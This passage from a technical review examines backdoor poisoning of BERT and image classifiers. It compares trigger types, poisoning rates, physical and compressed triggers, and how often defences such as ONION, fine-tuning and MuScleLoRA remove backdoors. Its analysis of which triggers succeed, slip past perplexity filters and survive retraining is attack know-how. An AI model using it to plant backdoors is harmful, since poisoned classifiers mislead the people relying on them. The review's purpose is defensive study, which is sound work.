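| Fixed sentence | 91.2% | 100% | 15.4% |
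| Sentence structure | 90.8% | 86.1% | 32.5% |
| Bible style | 90.3% | 77.3% | 29.0% |

Poisoning raised the success rate by about 88 points for rare-word triggers, but only about 54 for structure triggers and 48 for style triggers, because these two had lower success rates and higher baselines. The poisoned classifiers' accuracy on clean text was within one point of the unpoisoned classifier's 91.1%.

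They chose the texts to poison at random from both classes, so roughly half already had the target label. A model learns the trigger less well from such examples, and Cui and colleagues confirmed that clean-label attacks, which poison only texts that already have the target label, succeed less often. If they had poisoned only texts whose labels had to be changed, the weaker triggers might have done better at the same poisoning rate.

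*BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested the same four kinds of trigger on BERT, using three text datasets and a poisoning rate of 20%. The table shows the triggers' attack success rates without a defence.

| Texts | Clean accuracy | Rare word | Fixed sentence | Sentence structure | Bible style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 90.6–91.6% | 95.92% | 99.23% | 94.56% | 70.11% |
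| Hate speech | 89.1–91.6% | 99.01% | 99.99% | 98.27% | 85.47% |
| News | 94.0–94.3% | 83.55% | 100% | 93.55% | 99.83% |

The fixed sentence was the only trigger that worked almost every time on all three datasets. The Bible style was the weakest trigger on film reviews and hate speech, but it was nearly perfect on news. The rare word failed on about one news article in six.

That result is not typical of rare-word triggers on news texts. He and colleagues measured 99.9% with the same model and poisoning rate, but they inserted several rare words into each text, while Zhang, Gao and colleagues inserted one. The number of words may explain the difference, but the 2026 comparison gives no spread for these figures, so chance in training may also contribute.

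A sentence may work better than a word because the classifier can learn several of its tokens. In the simplified classifier from earlier sections, a single trigger word needs a weight of 10, while five tokens could have a weight of 2 each. Zhang, Gao and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that part of the sentence can be enough to activate the backdoor. Dai and Chen found higher success rates with longer sentences, which fits both explanations.

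The 2026 comparison reports no baseline rates, which matters most for style triggers. Their 99.83% success rate on news could include many articles that a clean classifier would also have given the target label.

Filtering the texts also changes the ranking. Cui and colleagues found that inserting rare words raised the perplexity of film reviews by 413 on average, making them much harder for a language model to predict, while inserting a sentence lowered it by 142. A defence called ONION deletes words that raise perplexity. When Zhang, Gao and colleagues applied it to film reviews, the rare word's success rate fell from 96% to 19%, but the fixed sentence's fell only from 99% to 87%. The rates for structure and style triggers hardly changed. ONION also reduced clean accuracy by about 4 to 5 points, because it deletes some ordinary words.

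### How common the trigger word is

A common word makes a weaker trigger because its other uses weaken its association with the target label. Suppose an attacker adds a word to 100 reviews and labels them all positive. If the word appears nowhere else, every review that contains it is positive. If it also appears in 900 ordinary reviews, half of them positive, only 55% of the reviews that contain it are positive, so the word by itself is a poor guide to the label.

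Li and colleagues measured this effect on BERT with IMDb film reviews, which are much longer than the SST-2 snippets. For words of different frequencies, they looked for the lowest poisoning rate at which the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. The required rate rose almost in a straight line with the word's frequency, and they estimated a lower limit for it:

ρ ≥ 0.092 d + 0.15

Here ρ is the poisoning rate and d is the share of training reviews that contain the word. Both appear to be percentages, since other interpretations don't fit the reported results. By this formula, a word found in 1% of reviews needs a poisoning rate of at least 0.24%, and a word found in 10% needs at least 1.07%.

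These figures suggest that BERT learns more than a link between a word and a label. In a training set of 42,500 reviews, a word found in 10% of reviews appears in 4,250, about half of them negative. A poisoning rate of 1.07% adds about 455 poisoned reviews, so ordinary negative reviews containing the word would outnumber them by more than four to one. A classifier that treated every use of the word alike could hardly give the target label to 90% of triggered reviews while still classifying ordinary ones correctly. BERT processes each token in context, so it may have learned to recognise when the word is out of place. But the formula gives only a lower limit, and the true ratio may be lower than four to one.

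Rare words needed the least poisoned data. They seldom appear in ordinary text, so the model learns about them mostly from the poisoned examples, and few other examples contradict those.

Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that medium-frequency words are arguably the best triggers, and they used such words to test their defence. Their reasons concern detection rather than success rate. A rare word that appears with only one label is easy to spot in a simple chart of words and labels. Some systems also replace all rare words with a single "unknown" marker, which would erase the trigger. This is less of a problem for BERT, which can usually break an unfamiliar word into known pieces.

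The position of the word also affected the success rate. When "director" was inserted into 0.5% of the training reviews, the attack succeeded 99.56% of the time if the word was always in the same position, but only 22.85% if its position was random. Random positions roughly doubled the poisoning rate needed for 90% success, to around 1%. In experiments by Truong and colleagues, moving a black square around in images also lowered success, but by at most 24 points. A fixed position probably gives the classifier a second way to distinguish the inserted word from ordinary uses of it. Dai and Chen inserted their sentence at random positions so that it would work anywhere in a review, which makes their success rates more impressive.

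Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models*, found signs of dilution when they attacked a model that searches for images using a picture and a written request for changes to it. An attack succeeded if the attacker's chosen picture was among the top 10 results when the trigger was "flower", or the top 50 when it was "red". For each word, the table compares two training sets with the same number of poisoned examples. The success rates are averages over three runs, with standard deviations.

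| Trigger word | Poisoned examples | Clean examples with the word | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| "flower" | 70 | 46 | 82.7 ± 0.3% |
| "flower" | 70 | 116 | 65.3 ± 1.2% |
| "red" | 919 | 613 | 69.4 ± 5.8% |
| "red" | 919 | 1,532 | 32.9 ± 4.4% |

When the trigger word appeared more often in clean text, the attack's success rate fell by 17 points for "flower" and by 36 for "red". Both drops are much larger than the spread between runs.

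Besides dilution, the way the poisoned requests were written may account for part of the difference in the table. In the sets with fewer clean uses, the poisoned requests had contained the trigger word from the start, while in the other sets the researchers had inserted it into copies of other requests. The way poisoned requests are written can evidently matter a great deal, because success for "flower" dropped to 4% when a chatbot wrote them, with the same numbers of poisoned (70) and clean (116) examples.

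### Why rewriting gives less even results

Triggers that rewrite the text have given less consistent results than fixed sentences. In the comparison by Zhang, Gao and colleagues, the success rate of the Bible-style trigger varied by 30 percentage points between datasets. The sentence-structure trigger's rate varied by only 5 points, less than the single rare word's. But on film reviews, the sentence-structure trigger succeeded 86% of the time in tests by Cui and colleagues and 98% in tests by Shen and colleagues. Different poisoning rates and choices of labels probably explain some of that gap.

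Another possible cause is that the rewriting fails. Inserting a word always puts the word into the text, but a paraphrasing model may return a sentence without the intended structure. The measured success rate then combines two groups of texts:

ASR = r · s + (1 − r) · b

When the trigger is a sentence structure added by a paraphrasing model, the measured success rate depends on how many rewritten texts have that structure, how often the backdoor works on them, and how many of the other texts get the target label anyway. Suppose 80% of the rewritten texts have the intended structure, the backdoor works on all of these, and 30% of the rest get the target label. The measured rate is 86%, the same as if every text had the structure and the backdoor worked on 86% of them.

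Telling these cases apart requires checking the structure of the rewritten texts. Cui and colleagues measured the rewritten texts' similarity to the originals, perplexity and grammatical errors, but none of these shows whether a text has the intended structure. Failed rewrites also harm training, because a poisoned example without the trigger is just a mislabeled text.

A style trigger is harder to check because style is a matter of degree. A style-transfer model might make one review sound almost like scripture and barely alter another. The trigger would then be strong in some texts and faint in others, as if the opacity of an image trigger varied from picture to picture.

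Ordinary texts may also contain the pattern already. Many texts have sentences that begin with "when" or "although", and because those texts have correct labels, they weaken the link between the structure and the target label, as ordinary uses of a common word do. An uncommon structure reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Some texts may also resemble the chosen style more than others, so the style could be a clearer signal in news than elsewhere. That might explain why the Bible style worked so well on news, but nobody tested this in these comparisons.

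Rewriting can also destroy information that a classifier needs, as in the review about dragons. In *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026) took classifiers trained only on clean data and measured their accuracy on texts that contain a trigger. The table shows the results for BERT, averaged over three runs.

| Texts | Inserted word | Inserted sentence | Sentence structure |
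|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 91.2% | 89.4% | 74.8% |
| News | 89.6% | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| Hate speech | 95.0% | 94.7% | 74.8% |

These classifiers had no backdoor, yet they mislabelled about a quarter of the rewritten film reviews and hate-speech texts. Even three language models with about 7 billion weights each, some 60 times as many as BERT, correctly classified only 78% to 79% of film reviews with the structure trigger, compared with around 96% of those with an inserted word. On hate speech, all five models that Chapagain and colleagues tested scored between 73.6% and 74.8% on the rewritten texts. Such similar scores from very different models suggest that the paraphrases cause most of the errors.

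These accuracies include texts from the target class and count mistakes in every direction, so they are not baseline rates. If the rewriting mostly makes hateful posts look harmless, it helps an attack whose target label is "harmless" and hinders one whose target label is "hateful". The same structure trigger can then succeed more often with the first label, even if the classifier has learned the structure equally well in both cases.

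For film reviews in the style of the Bible, Shen and colleagues measured a baseline rate of 80% with BERT, while Cui and colleagues measured 29%. The difference may arise partly because the two teams used opposite target labels or because their style-transfer models produced different texts. Subtracting one team's baseline from the other's success rate would be meaningless.

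## How the model and its training change the success rate

The same kind of poisoned data can produce a stronger backdoor in one network than in another. On flower photographs, Truong and colleagues measured an average success rate of 75% for a fixed black square on ResNet-50, but only 33% on NasNet-Mobile, a small network designed for phones. NasNet-Mobile had the lower rate even though it trained for longer, averaging 26.5 passes through the data across the triggers they compared, versus 14.6 for ResNet-50.

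NasNet-Mobile also classified fewer clean flowers correctly (83%, compared with 88%), so it may have learned everything less well, including the trigger. But clean accuracy does not generally predict how often a trigger works. On CIFAR-10, the full-size NasNet classified 93% of clean images correctly and ResNet-50 only 74%, yet the square worked 74% of the time on both.

### Frozen layers and network size

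Developers often start with a network already trained on a large collection such as ImageNet. They freeze some of its layers, keeping those weights fixed, and train the rest on their own images. Abad and colleagues did this in their 2023 comparison of trigger sizes and colours. One of their networks was AlexNet, an early design with five layers of filters followed by three fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives values from the whole previous layer.

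Training only AlexNet's last layer gave a success rate close to 0%. When the network was unfrozen layer by layer on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the backdoor began to work in most settings once all three fully connected layers could change. This makes sense because the last layer can only reweight features that earlier layers already compute. If none of those features responds clearly to a small square trigger, no choice of final weights will detect it.

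Abad and colleagues suggest that larger networks are more vulnerable because they can store more patterns, even from a very small part of the data. VGG has the most neurons of the four networks they tested and was usually the easiest to backdoor, especially when they poisoned only 0.5% of the images. AlexNet was usually the hardest.

Size does not explain the results well. GoogLeNet was easier to backdoor than AlexNet, which has about ten times as many weights. In the flower experiments, the square trigger worked more often on ResNet-50 than on the full-size NasNet, which has over three times as many weights.

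AlexNet and VGG end in very similar fully connected layers, and AlexNet became more vulnerable when more of it was trainable, although its size stayed the same. Abad and colleagues say they are not sure of the cause, but they suspect that dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, may play a part. Dropout comes before the fully connected layers in AlexNet but after them in VGG. They did not test this explanation by moving the dropout layers.

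The comparison of frozen networks was also uneven. Unlike AlexNet, the other three networks have batch-normalisation layers, which Abad and colleagues left trainable. These layers rescale values at many depths, so those networks could adjust their features to the trigger. AlexNet's near-zero success rate is therefore better evidence about how trainability affects the attack than about how AlexNet's design does.

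Small black or white patches in the middle of CIFAR-10 images worked as triggers only on AlexNet, so AlexNet was not the hardest network to backdoor with every trigger.

On TinyImageNet, the backdoor worked only after Abad and colleagues also unfroze some of AlexNet's filter layers, which lowered clean accuracy from about 46% to 22%. In this case, keeping those layers frozen gave both better accuracy and more protection.

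### Regularisation

Regularisation is a change to training that discourages some solutions, often by adding a penalty to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × penalty

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. In their repeated flower trials, Truong and colleagues tested four modified training methods, all forms of regularisation. One of them, soft nearest neighbour loss, lowered the average success rate from 82% to 51%.

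That penalty compares the values an image produces in the network's last hidden layer with those of other images in the same small batch:

penalty = −log( closeness to images with other labels / closeness to all other images )

Closeness is the sum of e^(−d²/T) over the images concerned, where d is the distance between two images' internal values and T sets how quickly the influence of distant images fades. As printed, the penalty is low when an image's neighbours have different labels, so it discourages the network from sorting images into tight, separate groups. Triggered images often form such a group, which may be why the backdoor became weaker. But the usual form of this loss is low when neighbours have the same label. Truong and colleagues don't comment on the difference, so their formula may contain an error, in which case this explanation would be wrong.

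Contrastive loss and logit squeezing also lowered the average success rate, but by less. Contrastive loss pulls images with the same label together and pushes the rest apart. Logit squeezing penalises large scores, which weakens ordinary features as well as the trigger, so it doesn't necessarily change which of them determines the label. Manifold mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images' internal values and labels, had little effect.

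Every method except manifold mixup slightly reduced clean accuracy, and contrastive loss reduced it most when the target label was "rose". Truong and colleagues conclude that regularisation can defend a model without much loss of accuracy, but this is too optimistic because an attack that still works half the time is a serious threat.

Training can also limit which weights change. In *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that BERT learns inserted words and sentences as triggers faster than it learns to classify ordinary reviews. They explain this with frequency, meaning how rapidly a network's output changes as its input changes. Networks tend to learn low-frequency patterns first, and BERT's response to triggered texts was almost entirely low-frequency, with a high-frequency share typically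 about a hundredth of that for clean texts.

Their defence, MuScleLoRA, freezes BERT's original weights and trains small added modules, which it scales to make the ordinary task easier to learn early. It also uses a few dozen trusted examples to guide each training step:

step = (1 − μ) × trusted direction + μ × ordinary direction

The trusted direction lowers the loss on the trusted examples, and the ordinary direction lowers it on the possibly poisoned data. At first μ is zero, so the trusted examples alone set the direction, and μ rises as training continues. Wu and colleagues report an average attack success rate below 15% across several kinds of trigger.

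### Retraining on clean data

A developer who has a backdoored model can train it further on trusted examples. This can disturb the model's response to the trigger, because real networks use many of the same weights for the trigger and for ordinary features, and the training adjusts those weights to suit clean images. It would not affect the backdoor in the simplified classifier from earlier sections, where clean images don't change the trigger weight.

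Truong and colleagues retrained their backdoored networks on clean images, about a quarter as many as in the poisoned set. The table shows the results for the fixed black square.

| Images | Network | Success before | Success after | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | ResNet-50 | 75% | 8% | 89% |
| Flowers | NasNet | 65% | 18% | 87% |
| Flowers | NasNet-Mobile | 33% | 5% | 81% |
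| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 74% | 4% | 74% |
| CIFAR-10 | NasNet | 74% | 9% | 93% |
| CIFAR-10 | NasNet-Mobile | 67% | 5% | 86% |

Clean accuracy changed by no more than two points. The paper gives no baseline rates, but we can estimate them roughly from the errors on clean images. ResNet-50 misclassified 26% of clean CIFAR-10 images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, about 3% of images would receive the target label by mistake, so the remaining 4% success rate may be little more than ordinary error. NasNet misclassified only 7%, which would account for less than one point of its 9% success rate. On flowers, ordinary errors would explain about 3 points of NasNet's 18% success rate, so its backdoor had partly survived.

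Truong and colleagues conclude that retraining a network for a few passes through clean data can make backdoors ineffective. This was true of most of their networks, but not of NasNet on flower images. In their tests, retraining also sometimes failed against high-opacity triggers that covered the whole image.

A backdoor can also survive retraining for a new task. Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored US traffic-sign network to classify Swedish signs, keeping its filter layers and training new fully connected layers on clean images. The table compares its accuracy on Swedish signs with that of a network without the backdoor, retrained the same way.

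| Original US network | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7% | 70.2% | 2.5 |
| Backdoored | 74.9% | 61.6% | 13.3 |

The Swedish network still classified 61.6% of the triggered signs correctly. Neither that figure nor the 38.4% it got wrong is an attack success rate. The network has five labels (information, mandatory, prohibitory, warning and other), which do not include the American label "speed limit". Its new layers were trained without the trigger, so training did not link it to one particular label. The 38.4% therefore covers misclassifications under any wrong label, and the network also made many of these errors without the trigger.

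The trigger lowered the backdoored network's accuracy by about 11 points more than the clean network's. The difference was largest for mandatory signs, where accuracy fell by 22 points in the backdoored network and 5 in the clean one. On warning signs, accuracy fell by 23 points in the backdoored network but also by 17 in the clean one, so most of the backdoored network's loss there probably came from the sticker covering part of the sign.

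The neurons that respond to the sticker are in the filter layers, which this retraining left unchanged. Freezing layers can therefore preserve an existing backdoor, although it can also make it harder for a network to learn a new one.

### Recent tests of defences for images

Researchers usually judge a defence by the attack success rate that remains afterwards, called the residual success rate, and by the loss of clean accuracy. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) tested three retraining defences on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning continues training on clean images. Fine-pruning first removes neurons that clean images hardly activate, and NAD trains the network to imitate patterns inside a copy that has already been fine-tuned.

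A backdoor counted as cleared if the attack's success rate fell to 5% or less. The three defences cleared the BadNets patch in all 33 tests, which covered 11 training runs. They cleared the backdoors from four other attacks, including a blended picture and reflections, in only 1 of 69 tests.

How the backdoored network was trained also mattered. Training usually takes smaller steps towards the end, but when Xu and colleagues kept the step size constant, the same defences cleared the patch in only 15 of 33 tests. In a setup with another version of ResNet-18, the attack still succeeded 37% of the time on average after fine-tuning and 48% after NAD, compared with about 1.5% in the main setup.

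Xu and colleagues also measured how much a defence lowers accuracy when there is no backdoor to remove, which matters to a defender who doesn't know whether a model has one. They trained matching networks with at most ten poisoned images, too few to implant a backdoor, and applied the same defences. Fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy by 1.01 points in the backdoored networks and 0.13 points in the matching ones. I-BAU, another repair method, lowered it by 3.85 and 5.70 points respectively.

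Some defences appear to improve a model because they finish its incomplete training. On networks made for the WaNet attack but without a working backdoor, the three retraining defences raised clean accuracy by 1.84 points on average. The benchmark had trained those networks with a constant step size, which left them less accurate than they could have been. When Xu and colleagues changed only the step-size schedule, the defences lowered clean accuracy by an average of 0.78 points.

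Overall accuracy can also hide large losses in single classes. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared the accuracy of each class before and after repair. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a repair method called ANP reduced the success rate of the BadNets attack to 5.7%. Overall accuracy fell by 1.9 points, but accuracy on the target class fell by 52. A 52-point loss in one of 100 equally common classes by itself lowers overall accuracy by only 0.52 points.

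The damage extended beyond the target classes. In 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair, the target class never had the largest loss. Each CIFAR-100 class has only 100 test images, so chance probably explains some of the smaller losses, but not a loss of 52 points.

Song and colleagues considered only versions of each repaired model with a residual success rate below 10%, and from those chose the one with the highest clean accuracy. This was reasonable for a study of hidden accuracy losses, but it makes the reported success rates a poor guide to what a defender can expect. Choosing a version this way also requires testing with the real trigger, which a defender often doesn't know. Against one attack, fine-tuning and NAD never brought the success rate below 10% on any of the three datasets.

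In their 2025 review, Abad and colleagues ran many defences with default settings. The table shows averages over several attacks and networks on CIFAR-100.

| Defence | Success, 0.5% poisoned | Success, 20% poisoned | Clean accuracy, 0.5% poisoned | Clean accuracy, 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIBD | 0.0% | 23.1% | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| Metasift | 8.3% | 68.3% | 12.6% | 9.1% |
| NAD | 32.0% | 25.0% | 65.1% | 62.1% |
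| PDB | 34.3% | 20.7% | 64.6% | 60.5% |
| BadExpert | 66.8% | 98.7% | 81.0% | 80.1% |

AIBD reduced the success rate to zero at the lower poisoning rate but left the models almost useless. BadExpert preserved clean accuracy but left most of the backdoors working. NAD and PDB seem to do better with more poisoned data, but the results for the two poisoning rates don't cover the same attacks. Abad and colleagues left out a clean-label attack at the higher rate because a whole class makes up only 1% of CIFAR-100.

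The ranking of the defences changed completely on ImageNet. Metasift, which selects clean examples before training starts, kept the success rate at 1% or less and clean accuracy at roughly 66% to 80%. Every other defence either left the backdoor working or ruined the model. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that some of the defences would probably perform better with settings other than the defaults.

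### Recent tests of defences for text

Zhang, Gao and colleagues compared four text triggers on three sets of texts and tested five defences against them. One of these defences, their own BadLLM-TG, uses a large language model to guess the trigger, then retrains the classifier on texts that contain the guessed trigger and have their original labels. The table summarises the 12 combinations of trigger and texts.

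| Defence | Average success | Lowest | Highest | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 70.1% | 100% | 91.9% |
| RAP | 83.8% | 59.4% | 100% | 88.3% |
| ONION | 68.6% | 6.8% | 96.5% | 89.7% |
| BadActs | 51.1% | 0.3% | 92.8% | 89.9% |
| MuScleLoRA | 29.6% | 0.8% | 99.96% | 87.1% |
| BadLLM-TG | 14.3% | 0.9% | 29.1% | 88.6% |

MuScleLoRA's average is about twice the limit that Wu and colleagues reported, and its results varied widely by trigger. On news, the defence reduced the attack's success rate to 2% for the rare word and 3% for the Bible style, but left it at 97% for the sentence structure and almost 100% for the fixed sentence.

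BadLLM-TG gave the most even results, but clean accuracy on film reviews with the structure trigger fell from 90.6% to 70.3%, a large loss that is not visible in its average. The clean accuracies on hate speech are also suspicious, since exactly 89.54% appears six times across three defences.

A success rate above zero after a defense does not prove that the backdoor survived. After BadLLM-TG, the Bible style still had a 25% success rate on film reviews. This is below the 29% baseline that Cui and colleagues measured, so it could come entirely from rewriting the reviews in that style.

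### What a low residual rate leaves open

Even if a repaired model has a low attack success rate for every trigger and class tested, it may still contain the internal features that the backdoor used, as *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) warns. Song and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which backdoors returned after repairs that had seemed successful. A defender should therefore retest a repaired model whenever someone retrains it for another purpose.

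If the defender doesn't know the trigger, repeating the test cannot show whether a model has a backdoor, because a low success rate for one pattern is weak evidence about another. Certified defences offer mathematical guarantees, but only under stated conditions. Training a model from scratch on trusted data avoids the old backdoor, but Song and colleagues point out that the original training data may be unavailable and the computation too expensive.

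## When the trigger in use differs from the trigger in training

Most of the tests described so far used the same trigger as in training. Outside the laboratory, someone may put the sticker a little lower on the sign, or a camera may blur it. A reviewer may happen to write half of a trigger sentence. The intended trigger may then fail, or something else may set off the backdoor (a false activation).

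Both errors depend on which feature the network learned. In the simplified classifier from earlier sections, the trigger was either absent (z = 0) or present (z = 1). A real network can respond partially to an altered trigger, as if z were between 0 and 1. If the trigger has a weight of 10 and the rest of the image contributes −5, the label changes at z = 0.5. A worn sticker with z = 0.4 then fails to activate the backdoor, while a harmless label on the sign with z = 0.6 activates it.

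The training data contain full triggers and clean inputs but few cases in between, so the loss only weakly constrains how the network responds to such cases. The network may respond only to near-exact copies and miss altered triggers, or it may respond to loose resemblances and produce false activations. It can also make both errors if it learned a different feature from the one the attacker intended.

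### Moving and recolouring an image trigger

A very small change can make a trigger much less reliable. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) trained two networks on CIFAR-10 with a 3-by-3-pixel black and grey square as the trigger, and poisoned a quarter of the training data. When they moved the square by two or three pixels in the test images, less than a tenth of the image's width, the attack success rate fell from 100% to below 50%.

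They also changed the grey pixels, which had a value of 128 in training. Darker values sharply lowered the success rate, but brighter ones made no difference. A detector that responds to the contrast between the grey and black pixels would behave this way, though they didn't test that explanation.

In a further experiment, they altered whole test images, as a defender who doesn't know the trigger might. They either mirrored each image or shrank it by a few pixels and filled the gap with a randomly positioned black border. The table shows the success rates for one of the networks, VGG-19.

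| Attack | Unaltered | Mirrored | Shrunk by 2 pixels | Shrunk by 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 100% | 1.1% | 22.7% | 1.6% |
| Blended patch | 100% | 0.9% | 40.8% | 1.8% |
| Clean-label, symmetrical trigger | 95.6% | 95.7% | 67.1% | 3.7% |

Mirroring moves a patch from one side of the image to the other but leaves a symmetrical trigger unchanged. The remaining 1.1% for the ordinary patch is probably not due to the backdoor, because the network misclassified 9% of mirrored clean images, or about 1% for each of the nine wrong labels.

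The patch was fragile even with a quarter of the data poisoned, so poisoning a lot of data doesn't by itself make a trigger tolerant of changes. The patch was more likely fragile because Li, Zhai and colleagues cropped the training images at random before adding it, so the network only ever saw it in one exact place.

Pasquini and Böhme (2020), in *Trembling triggers*, found a more gradual decline. They tested a published backdoored network that recognises 2,622 people and has a square pattern as its trigger. The network gave the target label to 89% of photographs with the unaltered trigger. The further they rotated the square or the more of it they covered, the less often it worked. Shrinking the square lowered the success rate much more than enlarging it did, and sharpening or softening it had almost no effect. Covering the upper left or the middle of the pattern lowered the success rate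 more than removing the same number of pixels at random.

A few changes raised the success rate, such as moving the square towards the centre of the picture. Pasquini and Böhme found no imperceptible change that brought the rate below 50%. This is consistent with the CIFAR-10 result, because a two-pixel shift in an image 32 pixels wide corresponds to a 14-pixel shift in a photograph 224 pixels wide. The trigger was unusual in that the attack's inventors had computed it from the network itself, so an arbitrary sticker might behave differently.

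Similarly, *DETOUR* (2026) reports that in object detectors, which find and label several objects in one picture, a trigger's effectiveness drops sharply as its position in use moves away from its position in training.

### Physical triggers

Photographing a real object combines several of these changes. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Emily Wenger and colleagues took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, with and without seven objects such as sunglasses, a bandana and stickers. They poisoned a quarter of the data and trained three face-recognition networks on it. Six of the objects triggered the backdoor at least 94% of the time on every network, except that white tape reached only 81% on one.

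The seventh object, a pair of earrings, worked as a trigger between 58% and 85% of the time. The team traced this to the earrings' position off the face, an area that has little effect on these networks' output. The earrings were in the same position during training, so a mismatch between training and use doesn't explain their weakness.

In most of this experiment, the triggers used in testing differed little from those used in training. The training photographs showed the objects indoors and outdoors, and the training procedure rotated and shifted the photographs at random, so the networks were trained on each trigger in many forms. The test photographs came from the same collection, with the same ten people and the same phone camera. The high rates are therefore weak evidence of how well the triggers would work for a stranger photographed with another camera.

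Two further tests introduced a mismatch. In one, the team blurred, compressed or added noise to only the test photographs. The success rate stayed high, especially for the larger objects, the bandana and the sunglasses, but for some of the others it fell gradually along with clean accuracy. In the other, networks trained on digitally inserted sunglasses and bandanas responded to the real objects about as often as to the digital ones.

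Pasquini and Böhme also compared digital and physical triggers. Eight volunteers held a printed copy of the square next to their faces in front of a webcam, in positions that matched the digital tests. The success rates were similar, although the network was usually less confident about the printed copies. In contrast, Li, Zhai and colleagues found that their standard backdoor could fail after printing. They printed some CIFAR-10 images with the trigger and photographed them from near and far, and the backdoor failed on every picture they show, but they show too few to estimate a failure rate.

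*BadNets* reports a similar anecdote with the opposite result. Gu and colleagues trained the network on digital stickers, which they scaled to the size of each sign but couldn't adjust for its angle because the data didn't record that. The network still recognised a real Post-it note in a photograph of a stop sign, so a backdoor trained with digital stickers can respond to a physical one.

One photograph in which the trigger worked gives almost no information about how often it works. If the true success rate were only 5%, a single attempt would succeed one time in 20, so the photograph can't rule out a rate that low with the usual 95% confidence. It also shows only one sign, photographed from one place in one light. A useful estimate would need many signs photographed at different distances and angles, with the failures reported as well.

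Chen and colleagues found reading glasses harder to use as a trigger than sunglasses in photographs of people wearing real glasses. The choice of object also matters with digital glasses.

Newer studies disagree about how fragile physical triggers are. *BadCLIP++* (2026), a paper on models that link images with text, describes older sticker triggers that became much less effective when the camera angle changed or the object was off-centre. Another older attack was vulnerable to poor light and partial covering. But *CIS-BA* (2025) reports that its own attack on object detectors lost only 5% of its success at extreme angles and longer distances. Both papers introduce new attacks, so their authors have a reason to make older triggers look weak and their own look robust. Physical triggers don't all fail when the view changes, but neither paper gives a rate that would apply to ordinary classifiers.

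### Compression

Many image files, including JPEGs, use lossy compression, which saves space by discarding detail that people hardly notice. A nearly invisible trigger may consist largely of such detail. In *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, Li, Chen and Chen (2026) tested how compression affects three attacks that are highly successful on uncompressed images. FTrojan slightly changes an image's frequencies, WaNet warps the image, and BppAttack reduces the number of colour shades. The table shows the attacks' success rates after compression for two networks.

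| Images | Network | FTrojan | WaNet | BppAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 12.5% | 77.6% | 44.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | 10.7% | 16.7% | 13.1% |
| Traffic signs | ResNet-18 | 30.6% | 72.3% | 42.3% |
| Traffic signs | MobileNetV2 | 16.1% | 60.8% | 22.8% |
| Celebrity faces | ResNet-18 | 31.2% | 79.0% | 32.7% |
| Celebrity faces | MobileNetV2 | 29.4% | 77.4% | 31.9% |

WaNet usually survived compression best, plausibly because its warp moves whole shapes and not just fine detail. Yet it failed almost completely on CIFAR-10 with MobileNetV2, so a trigger that survives compression with one network may not with another. The success rates of two clean-label attacks on traffic signs fell to 10% and 17%. The type of compression mattered little. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, FTrojan's success rate was 12% to 13% and WaNet's was 75% to 77% under both JPEG 2000 and another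 common format.

Some of the remaining success may be unrelated to the trigger. The paper gives no baseline rates. On the faces, FTrojan and BppAttack succeeded between 29% and 33% of the time on both networks, but the unpoisoned networks also misclassified about 23% of clean faces, and many of those errors could go to a common label.

The researchers compressed the images before training in this experiment, so much of the failure could come from networks that never learned the weakened trigger, rather than from a mismatch between training and use. In another test, they removed fine detail from the test images only, and the attack's success also dropped significantly. A nearly invisible trigger can therefore fail in use even after a network has learned it.

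Visible triggers seem far less sensitive. When Pasquini and Böhme skipped the JPEG compression of their test images, the success rate of their square pattern changed by less than two percentage points in every setting, and usually by less than one.

### Parts of a trigger sentence

False activations are easiest to see in text, where someone may write part of a trigger by accident. In *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) trained BERT on film reviews with a 14-word trigger sentence, "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend". They then inserted the full sentence or a shorter version into reviews outside the target class. The table shows how often each model gave these reviews the target label.

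| Inserted text | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Full trigger sentence | 6.2% | 96.0% |
| "I have watched this movie with my friends" | 6.9% | 94.4% |
| "I have watched this movie last weekend" | 6.7% | 92.7% |
| "I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema" | 5.8% | 39.6% |

Two of the shorter sentences worked almost as well as the full trigger. The clean model's rates are low, so the backdoor accounts for nearly all of the effect.

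The earlier example, in which each of the trigger's five tokens has a weight of 2, suggests why. If the rest of the review contributes −5, any three of the tokens bring the score to 1, which gives a 73% probability of the target label. The poisoned examples always contain the whole sentence, so training doesn't penalize the model for responding to only part of it. This tolerance keeps a long trigger working after small changes, but it also lets ordinary phrases with some of the same words activate the backdoor.

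Yang, Lin and colleagues looked for the cause in BERT's attention scores, which measure how much the model draws on each word. In the backdoored model, attention concentrated on the trigger sentence, and a shorter version still received a large share. This fits the explanation above, but attention scores don't prove that those words caused the answer.

They propose a measure of this problem, the false triggered rate. For a phrase S that is not the full trigger, it is

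FTR(S) = Pr [ f(x + S) = t | y ≠ t ]

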